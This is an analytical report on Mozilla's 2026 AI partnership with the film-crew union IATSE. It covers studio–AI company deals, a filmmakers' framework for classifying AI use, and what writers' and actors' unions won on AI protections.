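Mozilla's next event in Los Angeles was Copyforward, an invitation-only symposium on AI and copyright on 24 April 2026. It was the first day of Flux Festival, an arts festival, and Mozilla presented it with two centres at the University of Southern California (USC). Mozilla said in its announcement that courts, negotiators and companies were writing the rules while most of the artists affected weren't involved.

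Flux Festival's *Copyforward* lists IATSE as an invited participant alongside the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the law firm O'Melveny and Myers, and studios' in-house lawyers. This seems to be the earliest public sign of contact between IATSE and Mozilla, more than seven months before they announced their partnership. Neither the festival nor USC named the union's representative on its event page. The four panels covered whether the law could handle AI, Hollywood's contest with AI, Silicon Valley's plans, and whether anyone had consulted the artists.

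Copyright was a slightly odd choice of subject, since Mozilla had urged policymakers six months earlier to think "beyond copyright". The earlier advice was better for crews, because even film directors generally don't own the copyright in their work. The Trichordist's *Christopher Nolan, Human Made Human Paid* (2026) explains that the studios own it, although directors' income depends on how well the studios protect it. Crew members don't own the copyright either, but they receive a share of licensing money through their health and pension plans.

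Syed suggested the Mozilla Public License as a precedent for Mozilla's work in Hollywood. The licence lets anyone reuse code if they share their changes to the licensed files on the same terms, and she described the Hollywood work as a similar attempt to make consent normal. But such a licence works because the code's owner has chosen to attach conditions to it. A set painter can't attach conditions to a backdrop that belongs to a studio, and would need a union contract or a new law to gain similar control.

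Jeffrey Schneider, who runs USC's entertainment law centre and helped organize the symposium, hoped that scholars, dealmakers and artists would discuss "practical, fair solutions", according to USC Gould School of Law's *Where Cinema's Emerging Future Meets The Law Defining It* (2026). The university published an article on the event, *Who owns art in the AI age?* (2026), in September. No model contract or joint proposal for a law appears to have followed. The symposium may have helped bring about the December partnership, though neither partner has said so.

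The organizers of the 2025 assemblies had also told applicants that their ideas would feed into fellowships, grants and policy frameworks at Mozilla. The Foundation doesn't appear to have announced a fellowship or grant specifically for film crews.

### What Mozilla means by corporate accountability

In the December announcement, the partners cite principles that Mozilla adopted long before it worked in Hollywood. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla's Approach to Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out two: developers should build human agency into AI, and corporate accountability should be real and enforced. To these, Mozilla Foundation's *Internet Health* adds five values:

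- Privacy: people should decide how others use their data.
- Fairness: developers should try to minimize harm, including bias, and protect the workers on whom AI depends from exploitation and overwork.
- Trust: people should have control over their data and over what algorithms produce from it.
- Safety: developers should protect people from misuse of AI systems. Mozilla also includes the energy that AI consumes under this heading.
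- Transparency: people should be able to understand how a system reached a decision that affects them.

The partners call the second principle "enforceable corporate accountability". Mozilla Foundation's *Introduction to the Theory of Change* defines accountability as requiring companies to answer for AI systems that discriminate, abuse data or make people unsafe. This definition is narrower than a union might expect because it doesn't mention job losses.

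Mozilla expects enforcement to come mainly from governments and the public. The *Executive Summary* of the Mozilla Foundation's 2020 white paper calls for wider enforcement of existing laws, such as the European Union's data protection regulation, for new laws where necessary, and for regulators to have the data they need to examine AI. It also calls for citizens and consumers to pressure companies, but does not list collective bargaining. The paper's discussion of exploited workers concerns the people who build and maintain AI systems, not those whose jobs the systems change.

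The emphasis on consumers doesn't suit film crews very well. A person who distrusts a browser can switch to another, but an editor uses the program her studio chose. Film audiences are consumers too, and might press a studio to treat its crews better, but they would first have to learn how it used AI.

IATSE's method of enforcement covers some cases that Mozilla's doesn't. The union can take a studio to arbitration and win compensation, but it has no contract with the companies that develop AI, so it couldn't file a grievance against a developer that secretly trained its system on dialogue recorded for a film. A privacy regulator or the copyright owner might be able to act, and Mozilla's technologists could help them prove what had happened. If a studio used a lawful tool to replace its sound editors, the regulator would probably have no case, but the union might.

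In *Advancing AI Accountability in the US*, the Mozilla Foundation warns that audits of AI systems could become "performative check-box exercises" and asks regulators to ensure that auditors are independent. The same warning would apply to any audit Mozilla carried out for IATSE. Mozilla would need access to the systems, which no studio or developer has offered, and the freedom to publish results that embarrassed a studio or the union.

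In a 2024 review of its goals, Mozilla described uneven progress towards the principles. It found that governments were making progress despite "conflicting influences", but that the public still lacked good choices and "the people that broke the internet" were now building AI.

### Firefox, Google and the Foundation's money

The Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, helps to fund the Foundation's work, alongside grants and donations. Most of the Corporation's income has come from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine. In May 2025 Eric Muhlheim, the Corporation's chief financial officer, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that Firefox earned about 90% of the Corporation's revenue, and that about 85% of Firefox's share came from the Google deal. Those figures imply that Google supplied roughly three-quarters of the Corporation's revenue.

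Relying on Google's payments is awkward for a partner that criticizes Silicon Valley's power over entertainment. Google develops some of the leading AI models, including video generators that compete with film crews for work. Muhlheim also told the court that banning Google's payments could put Firefox out of business, so Mozilla and Google had the same interest in keeping them legal. If the foundation studied Google's tools for IATSE, it would be examining the products of the largest customer of the company it owns.

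The Mozilla Foundation has run public campaigns about YouTube, which Google owns, and Amazon, which has its own film studio. These campaigns are evidence that the money hasn't silenced it. But in November 2024 the Foundation laid off about 30% of its staff and closed its advocacy division, while saying that advocacy would remain part of its work. It may now be less able to run the kind of campaign its idea of accountability relies on.

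Mozilla has done little work on labour questions. It has written about exploitation in the AI industry and joined other philanthropies in an effort that included workers' rights, but it doesn't seem to have partnered with a union of IATSE's size before. The 2024 layoffs don't disqualify it as a partner, since plenty of nonprofits cut staff when money is short. Still, the union will have to supply most of the bargaining expertise.

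Los Angeles is also only one of the cities in a wider series of assemblies. Mozilla Foundation's page about the series, *Imaginative Intelligences*, lists Mumbai as the next city. A union that needs the same records for several years would want to know that Mozilla will still pay attention to Hollywood after moving on to other cities.

### Mozilla's own stake in AI

Mozilla both develops and criticizes AI. In *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*, Surman and Draief (2023) announced an effort to build trustworthy open-source AI tools independently of the technology giants. The wider Mozilla group now includes the AI company Mozilla.ai, an investment arm, and the Mozilla Data Collective, a marketplace for AI training data.

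The Data Collective, a data marketplace, opened in November 2025. According to *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (Gillin, 2026), it grew partly out of Common Voice, a Mozilla project to which more than half a million people have contributed speech data. Some contributors had begun to ask who profited when AI companies used the recordings. The marketplace lets them share their data freely, require attribution, restrict it to research or education, limit its use to certain countries, or ask for payment.

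These options resemble what IATSE has demanded from AI developers. An illustrator could offer drawings she owns on condition that buyers credit and pay her, and a group of illustrators might agree on common terms. IATSE would prefer unions to run any collective licensing for their members, and the Data Collective could supply the technical system. It could also compete with the union if members sold their data there individually for less than the union hoped to get.

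The partnership's own research creates a more direct conflict of interest. Developers could use detailed recordings of crew members at work to automate their jobs, and Mozilla's group includes a business that helps developers find data. There is no indication that Mozilla plans to sell such recordings, and selling them without permission would contradict the marketplace's basic principle. But individual consent might not be enough, because one editor could agree to share a method that hundreds of others use, and those others would suffer much of the harm.

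Mozilla's first partnership with a major AI research lab was with Mila, a research institute in Montréal. According to Mozilla, the two organizations want open-source AI to become a realistic alternative to closed systems. Their work on private memory might appeal to an editing department, which could use an agent that remembers a series' characters and past cuts without sending unreleased footage to an outside company. The same agent could take over much of an assistant editor's work.

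That example shows where Mozilla's interests and the union's diverge. In its advice to the White House on AI policy, Mozilla objected that a handful of companies could control the technology and that too much development happened in private. Open-source AI would address both complaints, and the union could have experts inspect it more easily, but it wouldn't necessarily save jobs. A free image generator displaces an illustrator as effectively as an expensive one, perhaps more so, and developers can't recall a model once people have copied it.

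Mozilla is therefore a more independent judge of studios than of technology companies. It has no evident financial reason to play down the harm a studio does to its crew. It has less incentive to criticize Google, or to conclude that crews would be better off without an open-source tool. IATSE could reduce the risk by having other researchers review any work on Google's products, and by barring AI training on recordings of its members unless both those members and their local agree.

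## Other 2026 efforts to shape AI in Hollywood

Several AI companies made agreements with Hollywood in 2026, including Google, which provides much of Mozilla's money and invested in a film studio in June. Bhorat argues that most of the technology industry's efforts in Hollywood have gone to studios and stars, and the agreements largely support his claim. Prominent filmmakers, a writers' union and the actors' union also tried to influence how Hollywood uses AI that year, but mostly on behalf of people above the line.

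### Agreements between studios and AI companies

| Announced | Companies | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Disney and OpenAI | Disney would license characters for AI videos and take a $1 billion stake (abandoned in March 2026) |
| March 2026 | Netflix and InterPositive | Netflix bought the company for $587 million |
| April 2026 | Wonder Project and Luma | A joint venture films actors and adds AI-generated settings |
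| June 2026 | Lionsgate and Runway | Lionsgate took a stake, and the two will develop films and series together |
| June 2026 | A24 and Google | Google invested a reported $75 million, and its AI lab will develop filmmaking tools with the studio |
| November 2026 | Disney and Adobe | Adobe will build AI models customized on Disney's properties |

Disney's agreement with OpenAI would have let users put more than 200 characters into videos made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. OpenAI then decided to discontinue Sora, and the two companies began winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). BusinessDay reported that no money had changed hands.

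Disney's next partner, Adobe, makes the video editing program Premiere and the image editor Photoshop. It will give Disney early access to new tools and build models that reproduce the look of Disney's characters and settings (Adobe, 2026). Disney's theme park designers already use one of these models to turn hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art. For an artist who used to spend one day sketching and three days painting, it could save up to three days. Adobe expects faster work to allow more creative projects, but Disney could also employ fewer artists. Adobe's announcement contains no promise about jobs.

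Because Disney owns the properties, crews' health and pension plans would receive no licensing money from these models. *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) reports that Disney has committed about $180 million to recruiting employees from the chatbot company Character.AI, and contrasts the company's spending on automation with its layoffs.

InterPositive, Ben Affleck's company, had fewer than 20 employees when Netflix bought it. By July, Netflix had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, mostly in post-production, according to The Standard's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*. Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, said the company was making better work "more quickly and efficiently" than it could by traditional methods. Many IATSE members work in post-production, so the effect on their hours could be large. The number of titles doesn't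 measure that effect, because Netflix might have used AI for one shot in one film and hundreds in another.

Wonder Project, a production company, and Luma, which makes AI video software, have developed a way to film actors without a green screen and place them in an AI-generated setting minutes later. The director Jon Erwin of Wonder Project says this preserves the core of filmmaking, which he describes as the relationship between "the actor, the director and the camera". His description leaves out set painters, carpenters and location crews, whose work a generated setting replaces most directly. The first feature film made this way, *Young Washington*, took more than $40 million at the box office, double its production budget. Although cinemas keep part of that money, the result gives other producers a reason to try the method.

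Lionsgate and Runway, an AI video company, describe the aims of their partnership differently. In Runway's (2026) announcement of the expanded partnership, its co-founder Cristóbal Valenzuela said the studios most serious about AI see it as "a creative resource, not a cost-cutting tool". Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice chairman, has described the partnership as an attempt to make higher-quality content for lower prices, according to NBC News' *For some in the industry, AI filmmaking is already becoming mainstream*. NBC also reported that Runway had reached an agreement with AMC Networks, a television company, covering marketing materials and shot planning.

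Lionsgate will also benefit financially if Runway's tools spread, because it owns a stake in the company. It acquired the stake without investing cash, according to Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio’s IP*. TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts* reported that the companies' first joint project is a series of AI-generated shorts based on existing Lionsgate films or shows, though they haven't said which ones. A studio that can require its crews to use AI may find it harder to judge a tool on its merits if it owns part of the tool's maker.

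A24 ended the credits of its 2024 film *Heretic* with a statement that it had used no generative AI. Less than two years later, it accepted an investment from Google. The Next Web's *Google invests $75 million in A24* reports that the terms don't allow Google to use A24's library. In *Google DeepMind signs AI research deal with film studio A24*, Rooprai and Chmielewski (2026) cite a source who said filmmakers will keep full creative control. Google wants its AI tools to be shaped by the "creators who use them." Those creators could include editors and production designers, but Google doesn't name any craft.

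Adobe, Runway and Google don't mention unions or any role for crew representatives in their announcements. Individual crew members may still take part, since Adobe plans to work with Disney's "creatives and technologists". But if a studio asks an illustrator it employs to improve an image generator, she can't easily object that the studio shouldn't use it.

There are exceptions to Bhorat's claim. Microsoft made its 2023 agreement with the whole AFL-CIO, and IATSE welcomed it. Engineers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, also worked with animators on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film that premiered in 2026. There may be more exceptions, because reporters are much more likely to cover a multimillion-dollar investment than a workshop for sound editors. Bhorat's claim is stronger on money and influence. In the largest agreements, the technology companies dealt with studios, and when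 they promised creative control, they promised it to filmmakers.

### The Kennedy group's framework

*Dear Upstairs Neighbors* is also the main example in *Human Generative Workflows*, a framework for describing how productions use AI. A private group of filmmakers and technologists released the framework in August 2026. Kathleen Kennedy, the producer who ran Lucasfilm until January, had organized the group's meetings since November 2023 with Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute (AFI).

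Rushfield (2026), in *First Look*, writes that he attended the meetings on condition that he not reveal the full list of participants. He says they included Oscar-winning filmmakers, well-known actors, senior studio executives and major Silicon Valley figures. The participants he names include the artist Refik Anadol, whose studio hosted the first meeting, and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. Lane considers the AFI neutral ground because the heads of the big studios and all the guilds have seats on its board. Rushfield doesn't name a crew union, although some crew representatives may have been among the 120 people at a larger event in August.

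The group argues that the term "AI" covers too many different things, from noise reduction to a synthetic actor. It proposes three categories for AI in a film's final footage:

- **Utility techniques** solve problems that have a correct answer, such as removing noise from a recording or erasing a stunt performer's wires from a shot.
- **Human generative workflows** give artists detailed control over generative models. The artists supply the material, judge each result and correct it.
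- **Machine generative** covers performances, voices, likenesses or stories that a machine produces from prompts in place of human creative work.

About 45 people, including animators who had worked at Pixar and DreamWorks, made the six-minute film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*. They painted concept art, trained small AI models on it, and drew rough animation for the models to follow. When they disliked a result, they painted over it and retrained the model. These artists had the kind of influence over their tools that IATSE wants for its members.

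However, the category doesn't depend on how many artists a production employs, so if 15 people could make the same film with equally close control, it would still be a human generative workflow. The group says such workflows are not for "replacing writers and actors", but gives no similar assurance about crews. It leaves "labor transition" for a separate discussion, along with training data, licensing, consent and economic policy.

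Copyright gives studios a reason to keep some artists involved, because competitors could freely copy machine-made footage that a studio can't copyright. But the group overstates the law when it labels everything in the second category copyrightable. Under the US Copyright Office guidance the group cites, each case needs separate analysis, and copyright protects only what humans contributed. A studio might also satisfy the law with one artist where it used to employ five.

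The utility category may matter most to crews because it includes work that visual effects artists and sound editors are paid to do, though the group treats it as the least controversial. Examples are separating mixed sound into individual tracks and rotoscoping, which is tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background. The group says most productions already use such tools without flagging them as AI.

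In the 2027 negotiations, a studio could use this category to argue that automated rotoscoping is an old technique and exempt from new limits. Article L already lets studios continue their past use of digital tools. IATSE could instead ask studios to report how many hours of work the tools in each category replace. The categories would also need to cover concept art and storyboards. The group applies them only to final footage, so they would miss an illustrator who lost her job to an image generator during earlier work on the film.

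The group next proposes a public glossary, cooperation with efforts to label films for audiences, and a standing body to revise the definitions. It wants talks about consent to start with machine-generated performances of actors, where it thinks agreement is closest, and to handle these separately from talks about human generative workflows. This could protect actors sooner, but crews would have to wait and would lose the support of their better-known colleagues.

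Nobody can enforce the framework, which the group calls an invitation to conversation. The site Magpie reviewed it and found the approach sensible, but doubted that filmmakers would decide how Hollywood uses AI. The definitions would become enforceable if unions and studios wrote them into their contracts. Awards bodies could also encourage disclosure. Duke University suggests that disclosure could draw attention to human work in crafts such as make-up, where productions sometimes add digital enhancements.

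### Cloak and the writers' scripts

In October 2026, the Writers Guild of America East announced a partnership with Cloak, whose software aims to make documents unreadable to most AI models but still readable to people. Phillips reports in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that guild members get the software free, and non-members who register a script with the guild can add it for $10.

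A writer could send a protected copy of a script to agents and producers, who might otherwise put it into an AI system. Tom Fontana, the guild's president, said members would no longer need to worry about AI companies training on scripts they had sent out. He also wanted to keep years of their work from being reduced to "an AI-generated summary of an email attachment".

Fontana's assurance goes further than the product description, because software that defeats "most" AI models leaves some that can read the script. Many models can also read pictures of text, so a model might be able to read a screenshot of any page that a person can read. A recipient could also retype the script. Phillips describes what Cloak should do but gives no test results.

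An independent test of Cloak would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give several AI systems the same scripts as attachments, screenshots and scans, with and without Cloak's protection, and ask each system to summarize the plot. They would have to repeat the test as new models came out, because writers can't update copies they have already sent.

Cloak could be useful even if it is easy to defeat, because an assistant with 50 scripts to summarize by Monday may not bother to photograph every page. But the software gives a writer no new legal claim if her script ends up in an AI system. She would still have to find out what had happened and then rely on copyright law or her contract.

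Such a tool would help film crews less than screenwriters. A screenwriter often has an unsold script to protect, but a set designer usually draws for a studio, which owns the drawings and can give clean copies to its AI partner. A version for pictures might help illustrators who send their portfolios to possible employers.

### The writers' and actors' contracts

Writers' and actors' contracts give them firmer protection because their unions can take a studio to arbitration. Under rules the Writers Guild won in 2023, a studio can't require writers to use AI software and must tell them when material it gives them is AI-generated. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won requirements for consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of an actor. A studio must also notify the union and give it a chance to bargain when it plans to use a synthetic performer, an AI-generated character who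 isn't a copy of any particular actor.

The writers' and actors' unions both negotiated new contracts in 2026. Any gains on AI apply only to writers and actors, and crews will remain under Article L until July 2027. Writers have the right to refuse AI tools, which is what some IATSE members most wanted in 2024.

SAG-AFTRA has also tried to penalize the use of synthetic performers, and Duke University recommends a similar approach for crews. If a synthetic performer costs a studio as much as an actor, the studio saves nothing by replacing the actor. Setting a charge for crew work would be harder. A synthetic performer takes one identifiable role, but an editing tool might save 20 people two hours each per week. The union would need to know about those 40 hours before it could ask a studio to pay for them.

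The writers' and actors' unions went on strike in 2023 but settled without one in 2026. World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) argues that the unions "abjectly surrendered" because their leaders accept the power of the media conglomerates and act as extensions of management. It criticizes the unions' whole strategy, and AI is only one of the issues on which they might have demanded more.

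The article responds to a Hollywood Reporter piece that collected explanations from the people involved. They cited job losses, the unions' need to fund their health plans, and new leaders on both sides. They argued that members couldn't risk another strike with so little work available.

That is a reasonable defence. Production in Los Angeles was 3.3% lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, as the World Socialist Web Site itself notes. But if the unions postpone the fight over AI until they are stronger, studios may by then have planned their budgets and schedules around the new tools, which would make limits harder for them to accept than in 2026.

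IATSE will face a similar choice in 2027, but its health plans receive contributions for each hour worked. If the union accepted weak AI rules in return for a higher hourly contribution, and AI then reduced the number of hours worked, the plans could lose some or all of the money they had gained. For example, if the hourly contribution rose by 10% and hours fell by 10%, the plans would receive 1% less than before.

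### What crews still lack

Crews still have no public figures on how AI has changed the amount of work in each craft. Netflix could measure this for the editors, sound crews and visual effects artists on its roughly 300 titles, and Disney could do the same for concept artists who use Adobe's sketch tool. Neither company has much reason to publish the results, especially if they show large savings and a contract negotiation is approaching.

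Crews also have no guaranteed part in designing the tools. The animators on *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* influenced the tools they used because they were making that film, and the next production may give its artists less say. A union representative could speak for people who weren't on the project, and could argue against building a tool at all without risking her next job. Google expects the goals of its work with A24 to change over time, so the two companies could still invite representatives of the camera, editing and sound locals. IATSE can't require them to, but in 2027 it could ask the major studios to include its representatives in their own AI projects, including Disney's with Adobe.
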